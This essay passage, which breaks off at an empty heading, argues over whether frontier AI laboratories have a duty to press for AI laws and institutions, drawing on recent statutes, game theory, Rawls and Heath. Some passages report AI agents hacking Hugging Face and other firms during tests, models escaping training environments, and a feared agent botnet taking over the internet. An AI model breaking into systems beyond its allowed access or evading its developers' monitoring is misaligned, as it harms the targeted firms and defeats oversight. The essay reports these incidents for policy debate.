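# The duty of AI laboratories to advocate for public institutions and policy before powerful AI arrives

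## What laboratories might owe society, and how the question arose

Frontier AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few people dispute that these companies must take care over the products they release, but there is disagreement about whether they owe society anything more. Some of their executives and employees hold that a firm that expects its technology to transform work, medicine and war within a few years should press governments to prepare before it arrives. Some critics answer that such pressure mostly serves the companies, or that nobody gave them a mandate to steer policy. Others say that legislators cannot yet know what laws to write, or that a firm with these expectations should stop building the technology.

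The disagreement starts because AI develops faster than legislatures act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observed that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier but now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms, while Congress can need several years to act. Amodei has an interest in the matter, but the EU's AI Act is independent evidence that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 2023 the EU was scrambling to rework the text for systems of that kind, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act has applied in phases since August 2024. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* dates the bans on certain practices to February 2025, the obligations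 on developers of general-purpose models to August 2025, and the power to enforce those obligations to August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

American states have moved faster, though not always by much. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. California took only a year, from January 2025 to January 2026, but its law requires little beyond disclosure and replaced a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

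Governments also have quicker tools than statutes, such as executive orders. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model named Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. The White House was soon studying an executive order, and a senior official, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing future models only after they had been "proven safe". The order came out in June, but by then, according to CSIS, it had shrunk to a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government early access.

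### Societal readiness

Societal readiness is how well a society's laws, agencies, defences and safety nets can cope with a particular AI capability when it arrives. A country whose banks can withstand automated hacking may have no plan for a sudden loss of office jobs, so it isn't useful to call a society ready or unready for AI as a whole.

Readiness also takes more than legislation. New York enacted a frontier AI law in December 2025, but the state office that will administer it and receive the companies' reports got its first full-time employee only nine months later, in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to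 Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Unready institutions sometimes block benefits, and Amodei's example is drug approval. A typical candidate spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, partly because the procedures are designed on the assumption that most candidates do not work and many are unsafe. If AI multiplies the number of good candidates, the pipeline will jam unless the agencies decide in advance what evidence from simulations they would accept. Unemployment raises a more basic problem of measurement. Governments hold data on jobs that companies lack, and Amodei wants them to expand their statistics so that they can track displacement as it happens. A bill aimed at AI developers would not by itself supply the staff that New York lacked, the procedure that the drug agencies need, or the statistics that the labour ministries need.

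### Seven things a laboratory can do

Advocacy, as the word is used from here on, covers any act by a company meant to change law or public institutions, from public warning to drafting bills and funding campaigns. It is only part of what a laboratory might owe. The possible acts form a rough scale:

1. Deploy safely. OpenAI waited more than six months between finishing the training of GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023, and used the time for testing.
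2. Disclose. With GPT-4 OpenAI published a "system card", a document describing the model's dangers, the tests behind that description and the safeguards.
3. Warn. Amodei has repeatedly told interviewers and readers that AI may destroy jobs faster than people can find new ones, and calls being open about AI's risks "my duty as an AI leader".
4. Endorse a bill. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025, before it became law.
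5. Draft a bill. In June 2026 Anthropic published a legislative proposal for compulsory testing of frontier models.
6. Fund campaigns. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" when it published its policy proposals that month. Amodei's essay does not spell out what the money would buy, so this is a pledge of political spending in a loose sense only.
7. Hold back a model. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April 2026.

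Warning, endorsing, drafting and funding are advocacy. Safe deployment, disclosure and withholding a model concern the company's own conduct, although they can have political effects. CSIS, for example, credits the restricted release of Mythos with prompting the Trump administration to first consider government review of models before release.

An argument for one of these acts may not support another. If laboratories know things about unreleased models that nobody else knows, that is a good reason for them to disclose, and probably to warn. It is a weaker reason to endorse a particular bill, because judging a bill also takes knowledge of courts, agencies and budgets, where engineers have no special expertise. It is an even weaker reason to fund a campaign, since money can sway an election whether or not the donor knows anything. The duty to avoid causing harm supports safe deployment and,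 if the danger is large enough, holding back a model, but a company could fully meet that duty without ever speaking to a legislator.

Objections to one act on this scale often don't apply to the others, either. Someone who thinks it improper for a company to write the rules that will govern it may still want it to publish its test results. In much of the public debate over whether laboratories "should advocate for regulation", people don't distinguish between these acts.

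### The Collingridge dilemma

The question of when to act is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse, and to keep looking for signs of error after making them. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

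Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. Amodei uses it to explain why Anthropic asked for so little in 2023 and 2024. The company expected grave risks but could not say what form they would take, and it feared that a detailed law would impose pointless duties while missing the real dangers. His evidence is Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixes requirements for future models, he writes, those that hardly matter can take 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. That figure is an executive's illustration, not a measurement. The EU's experience is better evidence because its legislators had no stake in the argument. They began with a draft that predated ChatGPT and had to rework it.

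The second half applies whenever a decision is hard to reverse. Once a developer has published a model's numerical weights, nobody can recall the copies. Amodei similarly worries that fast growth and extreme inequality could set in together and then be very hard to undo.

The speed of change may be new. Cars took decades to go from novelty to necessity, which left time for several rounds of legislation. If an AI capability does the same in two or three years, the period in which legislators understand it and can still shape it easily may be shorter than the time they need to pass a law. Collingridge's own remedy would then mean passing laws that gather information and are easy to amend. Some current statutes have such features. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend updates, and the EU's AI Office can apply the strictest rules to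 a model that falls below the usual threshold of computing power.

None of this tells a laboratory to lobby. It does make early information valuable, and much of that information sits inside the laboratories.

### From the 2018 charter to the calls of 2026

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit, published a charter that already went beyond product safety, though it did not call for legislation. The charter concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's mission, as quoted in TIME, describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI committed to providing public goods that would help society through the transition to AGI. It expected to publish less of its research over time and to share more work on safety, policy and standards. It also promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first,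 it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

That call came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain scale of capabilities, and should require safety tests and independent audits. The same month OpenAI's leaders suggested that governments or companies might agree to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier. This was an early version of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In July Amodei testified before the Senate, and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary public commitments to the White House on matters such as testing before release and the security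 of model weights. No law enforces these commitments.

California tried to turn such promises into law. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million of computing. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. CSIS judges that it went much further than the EU's Act. The laboratories disagreed about it. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, former insiders testified at a Senate hearing in Washington. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the widest gap between insiders and the public concerned artificial general intelligence, which the leading companies were treating as "an entirely serious goal". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047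 on 29 September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

The next bills were more modest. Newsom commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. That summer Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have been a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Newsom then signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), a year to the day after vetoing its predecessor. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final version on 27 March 2026 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE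 Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws at some stage contained a duty to hire outside evaluators, which CSIS reports was removed from both amid opposition from industry. Illinois kept the duty in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

By then one laboratory was asking for more than the states had enacted. In his June essay, Amodei declared the period of transparency over and called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block a release. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, and in September Amodei too called for a slowdown. These demands are close in substance to Altman's original position in May 2023, and stronger than any American law passed in between.

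### What the law requires in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. Four main laws affect the laboratories. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply in December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027.

SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency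 Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The published framework must cover internal use too, and a developer that reports an incident must say whether internal use was involved, so the state gets some information about systems the public has not seen. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting dangers to the authorities.

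The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow the same plan closely enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. They differ mostly in deadlines, fines and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (most advanced models) |
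|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days by severity, under a voluntary code |
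| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |

All three state laws are transparency laws that make developers publish safety procedures and report incidents but do not let government block a model. New York and Illinois come closest to allowing this, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact persons, not the model's safety. The audit required in Illinois checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass. It is therefore narrower than a safety audit of models, which is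 how Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* introduces it.

The EU's regime reaches further. A developer that knows it is building a model of the most advanced class must notify the Commission. It must also assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as weapons and loss of control. Since 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The Act also allows it to have a model withdrawn from the market. The EU's lower threshold covers more models. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more above 10²⁵. Such counts depend on outside estimates and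 may well miss models. Even the EU does not require a laboratory to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

The first hard cases show how far the two approaches differ. The Commission is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms, and it could open formal investigations as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under California's SB 53, such a break-in counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the loss of control kills or injures somebody, if the harm reaches the catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that markedly raised catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and hid nothing from its developer could fall outside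 the state's reporting duty.

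## The case for a duty to advocate

The people who want laboratories to press for new laws and institutions tend to give their reasons piecemeal, in essays, open letters and comments to reporters. In its strongest form their argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI laboratories learn before anyone else what the next systems can do.
2. They create the risk, and they earn money by creating it.
3. When they speak about the risk, governments and the press listen.
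4. Institutions take longer to build than the capabilities they will have to cope with.
5. No company can remove the danger by restraining only itself.
6. Anyone who helps to create a serious danger, sees it coming before others do, and can help them prepare at modest cost ought to do so.

If all six premises hold, laboratories ought to press for institutions and policy before the capabilities arrive. Premises 1 to 5 are factual claims, which can't establish a duty without a moral premise. The sixth is that moral premise, and advocates often leave it unstated.

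### How Amodei, Lehane and the employees argue

Amodei comes closest to stating a duty to advocate in his June 2026 essay, where he calls openness about AI's risks his duty. He disagrees with some people in the industry who think AI merely needs better marketing. He argues that people worry because the risks are real, and that public concern in response to honest warnings is part of democratic accountability. The essay's call for legislation rests more on timing than on duty. Evidence of danger, early economic benefits and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act, and Amodei feared that their early steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

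Amodei had been more cautious in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he argued that government rules differ from voluntary acts because they can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He thought the most constructive course at that point was to advocate limited rules while learning whether the evidence would support stronger ones. By June he thought it did, chiefly because of what Mythos could do to software.

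By September Amodei wanted the AI companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

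In the essay, Amodei also explains why he had not asked for this in 2023, when others called for a pause. He argues that nobody knew then how they would use the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the failures that safety researchers needed to study. Today's models show those failures, so he thinks an extra year or two would be useful. He proposes to gain that time in three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It cannot take the other two alone, and some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

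*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them, and are not fixed like those of a dice throw. Amodei therefore includes advocacy for suitable "guardrails", along with careful engineering, among his reasons for founding Anthropic. He still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

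Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes the company's case for prompt legislation without mentioning a duty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) borrows an idea from a colleague, Greg Brockman, who had described a limited period in which defenders can use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before attackers get similar tools. Lehane argues that policymakers have a similar period in which to set up safeguards before capabilities outrun the institutions that govern them. He therefore prefers an imperfect law soon to a better one later, and wants Congress to act before it adjourns.

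Lehane also makes an argument that would hold even if AI progressed slowly. Frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, which he calls a fragmented system of "private governance". Public standards with independent verification would take some of that power away from the companies. On this view, a laboratory that stays out of politics is not neutral, because without law the laboratory itself decides what risks the public runs.

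The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask for tools to pace AI development but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

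That restraint let people with very different views sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir, includes 70 public comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous but wants the option to slow down. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, calls the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal", especially without international governance.

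The copy shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, nearly half of them from Anthropic. Andrew Trask, whose tally Mowshowitz quotes, used staff numbers on LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what most employees think, but better evidence of what the leadership thinks, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

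### What laboratories know, and who listens

Laboratories know some things before anyone else does. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reported, and no statistical office could have learned this from public data. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote in a comment that many politicians still think the capabilities might be marketing, while people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

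The Hugging Face attack shows the limit of this head start. OpenAI knew better than anyone what its models could do in an evaluation, but for some days it knew less than Hugging Face about what they had actually done. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

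Laboratories create the risk, and this is compatible with the claim that no company can solve the problem alone. The two seem to conflict because, if many companies can build powerful AI, as Amodei argues, one company's withdrawal might change little, so the company seems responsible for less of the danger. But each driver in a smoggy city contributes to the smog, even though none could clear the air by staying at home, and it is reasonable to expect drivers to support a rule on exhausts. The comparison only works if a laboratory accepts its share of the blame and does not treat the race as something that merely happens to it.

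The laboratories have had the attention of governments for years. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, reported by TIME, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. No federal law on frontier AI followed. Specific incidents seem to have moved legislators more than general alarm did. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, backed the employees' letter within a week. His statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), cites both the warnings of the people who build AI and the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their training environments. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly,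 2026). One cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents, but legislators knew much of what they cited because the companies had disclosed it. This suggests that laboratories may be most persuasive when they disclose plain facts.

### Lead time: the New York and Illinois laws

The legislative timelines in New York and Illinois are a useful test of the claim that institutions take a long time to build, because both legislatures acted quickly by the standards of the field.

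| | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signs | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Law takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Wait from signing to effect | About 12 months, or 9 from the final version | Just under 6 months |
| Yearly outside audits begin | Not required | January 2028 |
| Wait from signing to audits | – | Almost 18 months |

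The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

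If they are right, the reporting duties in both states begin just in time, on the first day of the year in which AI research is likely to be automated. The Illinois audits begin too late, because there is a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo experts at nearly everything before the companies that build it have to be audited. With the same eighteen-month wait, audits would begin in January 2027 only if the governor had signed the law in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic restricted Mythos and a year before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack.

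The same arithmetic shows how much waiting for evidence can delay a law. The RAISE Act takes effect about eighteen months after New York's legislature passed it. If legislators had waited for OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 and passed the Act that day, it would have taken effect in early 2028, assuming the same interval.

All of this depends on the forecast, which people inside the industry disagree about. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety evaluation platform at Meta, expects superhuman AI in three to ten years, according to a comment on the saved list. If that is right, the Illinois audits will start in time, and the legislature could even amend the law after seeing the first results. Slower institutions could still arrive too late. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models, so a regime built at that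 speed would not be ready if superhuman AI arrived within five years. The international system for pacing AI that the signatories want is unlikely to be built any faster.

Another version of the lead-time argument does not need a forecast. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to attempt it sooner or later, and policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out the options by then. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, signed the letter for a similar reason. Sawyer thinks careless pacing could do more harm than good, and would rather see a planned attempt than one improvised in a crisis. This reasoning supports early design work even for people who hope no government will ever use the result.

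### A game with two laboratories

Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party has good reason to make a choice that leaves them all worse off. A small example shows why a law might help. Suppose two laboratories each choose between caution and racing. The numbers are illustrative and represent how well a laboratory does overall, counting both its profits and its share of any harm.

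| A laboratory's own choice | Result if the rival is cautious | Result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |
| Racing, with a legal penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, a laboratory whose rival is cautious gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival races, the laboratory gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when both could have had 3 by being cautious.

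A penalty of 2 for racing reverses this. A laboratory that races now gets 2 against a cautious rival, when caution would get it 3, and −1 against a racing rival, when caution would get it 0. Caution is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both laboratories choose it, and each gets 3 without incurring the penalty.

Any penalty above 1 would deter a laboratory that was certain to be caught, because racing never gains it more than 1. If the laboratory instead weighs the penalty by its chance of incurring it, a penalty of 2 works only when the authorities detect more than half of all racing. This is one reason Amodei puts embedded evaluators ahead of any agreement on speed. A speed limit cannot be enforced unless someone can check it, and outsiders cannot easily see how fast a company is moving.

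In the example, the law raises each laboratory's payoff from 1 to 3, so even a purely selfish company has reason to ask for it. That makes a duty to ask for the law easy to fulfil. It also makes asking poor evidence of good character, since a company can call for limits on AI development while developing AI as fast as it can.

Laboratories might sometimes manage without a law. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to race forever once the other has raced. A laboratory that breaks the truce then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With these numbers, the truce holds if each laboratory values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But rivals have to notice the breach, and later rounds have to matter. A company that expects AI to begin improving itself may think that a single lead will decide every later round.

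The race may also be less severe than the table assumes. If a lone racer got 2 instead of 4, each laboratory would prefer caution as long as it trusted the other to be cautious too. A public letter can supply some of that trust. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, seems to agree. He wrote beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people in the laboratories, and in both China and the US, know that the others also want to slow down. But if a lone racer does get the most, the letter would not change what each laboratory does, however many people signed it.

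A third way out is Amodei's "Race to the Top," in which the market rewards caution. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a reward above 1 for caution would have the same effect as a penalty above 1 for racing. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff if even the best company's practices fall well short of what safety requires.

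Anthropic's own conduct suggests that the reward is too small to bring about what Amodei thinks necessary. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while the law he proposes would make every company wait 60 to 90 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These are real sacrifices and better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but the gap between 14 and 60 days gives a rough idea of how far even a willing company will go by itself.

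The table covers only laboratories that the law can reach. A laboratory in another country faces no penalty, so a domestic law could leave cautious domestic companies with the 0. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and is much more worried about an arms race with China. The table also assumes that the laboratories are equals, although a company in the lead may have the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal. Competition law is an obstacle to private agreements between the companies, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the laboratories' request for an exemption a ruse.

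### Rawls and the duty to build institutions

The moral premise has a precedent in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999). Rawls held that people have "natural duties" to one another, regardless of their promises or the offices they hold. A fundamental one is the duty of justice, which requires people to support and comply with just institutions that already exist and apply to them. They must also "further just arrangements not yet established", at least where they can do so without too much burden on themselves.

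Rawls's duty does not depend on consent, so a laboratory could not escape it by replying that nobody had appointed it to improve the law. The duty's limit on how much one must sacrifice also supports the case for advocacy. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival, while one that asks for a common rule loses very little. The duty therefore seems to require advocacy more readily than unilateral restraint. But the limit applies to duties to bring about some good. A company that endangers other people also has a duty not to harm them, which it cannot set aside merely because the duty is burdensome.

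Rawls stated the duty for individuals, though, and described it as holding between equal moral persons. It applies most naturally to the employees who signed the letter, or to Amodei as a citizen with unusual knowledge. Applying it to a corporation requires a further argument, particularly when the corporation is spending its shareholders' money. The duty also leaves open which arrangements are just, so two people who accept it can disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model.

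Rawls also uses "noblesse oblige" to mean that people who hold public office, or who have used a favourable position to advance their aims, take on further obligations towards the system that served them. A laboratory that has grown rich under American law would seem to have these obligations, but they tie the privileged to a just scheme that already exists. They are a good reason to obey the law and not undermine it, and a weaker reason to build new institutions.

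The political philosopher Laura Valentini doubts that the duty of justice can account for most of what people owe one another when institutions are missing or unjust. In *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* (2021), she argues that the duty becomes less demanding the more the injustice comes from other people's failure to comply. She concludes that most of our obligations in these circumstances come from beneficence, the duty to help others. Valentini is writing about the distribution of resources, but applied to AI, her argument has the uncomfortable implication that a careful laboratory would owe less as a matter of justice the more recklessly its rivals behaved.

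That may be a better foundation for the case, but a duty to help depends on whether the action would help. A laboratory that supports a bill out of beneficence needs good reason to think the bill will make people safer, and Amodei himself noted in January that regulations often backfire.

### Heath and profits from market failure

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath starts by asking why society lets firms pursue profit at all. He answers that under the right conditions competition makes profit-seeking benefit everyone, because firms can only make money by offering what people want at a good price. These conditions are demanding, since prices must reflect all the costs of production, buyers must know what they are buying, and no firm may be able to shut out its competitors. When one of these conditions fails, a company can make money without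 benefiting anyone else, and the justification for its profit disappears. Heath concludes that firms should not exploit such failures, even where the law lets them.

Suppose, again for illustration only, that an AI laboratory can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model three months early, but the early release carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the gain. A company that had to bear that cost would wait. A company that expected to escape most of it, because victims could not trace the harm or because it could never pay the full amount, would release the model early and keep the profit while outsiders bore most of the risk.

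Heath's list of what firms owe covers lobbying, mainly through prohibitions. He holds that firms should not oppose regulation that aims to correct a market failure, and should not seek tariffs or similar protection from competitors. A laboratory that quietly worked to remove an audit requirement from a bill, merely to save money, would break the first rule if the audits would reduce the danger to outsiders. One that lobbied for costly licences to keep start-ups out would violate the spirit of the second.

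None of this amounts to a duty to campaign for regulation, which would require extending Heath's view. If a company profits from a risk it does not pay for, and competition would ruin it if it gave up that profit alone, then supporting a rule that binds every competitor may be the only way it can stop. The extension seems reasonable, but the company has to show that acting alone would be ruinous, not merely inconvenient. Without requiring such proof, Heath's own position supports the firmer conclusion that laboratories should not obstruct good laws, whatever duty they have to promote them.

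### Which acts the argument supports

The argument most directly supports disclosure. When a laboratory publishes what a model did in testing, how much of its own research AI now performs, or how an agent escaped, it gives legislators facts they can use whatever they think of the company's politics. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that democratic decisions are impossible when the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. Some details, such as those of an unrepaired software flaw, would help attackers if published, but a laboratory can share them privately with the government or the affected firm.

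The case for a duty to warn is nearly as strong. Warning involves more interpretation, because a laboratory that predicts mass unemployment is making a claim about employers as well as about its models. But a warning coerces nobody, and others can dispute it. If laboratories have a duty to warn, they also have to be candid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI likely to destroy humanity, complained that the employees' letter understated the danger. He argued that engineers who disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge would not begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures. That is a sensible compromise for a petition, but the heads of three laboratories had signed the 2023 statement, which used the word "extinction".

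Endorsing or drafting a bill also requires the laboratory to be competent to judge what a law will do, and disinterested enough for others to trust its judgement. Amodei's January essay explains why the standard should be higher here: a law binds people who never accepted the laboratory's view of the risks. A laboratory's view of a bill can also change quickly. Lehane acknowledges that OpenAI now supports some California bills it had earlier declined to endorse, having reconsidered them after the recent jump in capabilities. It was right to reconsider, but a legislator who had relied on its earlier judgement would have been working from a view the company no longer holds.

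Advocates can fairly reply that somebody has to turn technical facts into workable rules, and that legislators who never consult engineers will write bad ones. That is a good reason for laboratories to answer legislators' questions, comment on drafts and explain what a test can and cannot detect, but it does not show that a laboratory should write the bill. Outside experts can do that if the laboratories disclose enough information.

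Donations are the hardest form of advocacy to justify on these grounds, because they pass on no knowledge. The case for funding campaigns therefore rests almost entirely on the donor's good judgement and good faith, which outsiders are least able to check. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI expressed a similar worry beside his signature on the employees' letter. He called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, but he thought that governments need to understand what is coming.

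## The objection that advocacy serves the companies

Krisciunas's worry has a long history in economics. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, at the public's expense, and critics suspect it whenever a laboratory asks for a law. Some critics expect the laboratories to seek heavy rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, while others expect them to seek weak rules that the industry designs for itself. A legislator who guards against one danger can make the other worse, for example by exempting so many companies that the law does little.

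### Regulation that an industry acquires

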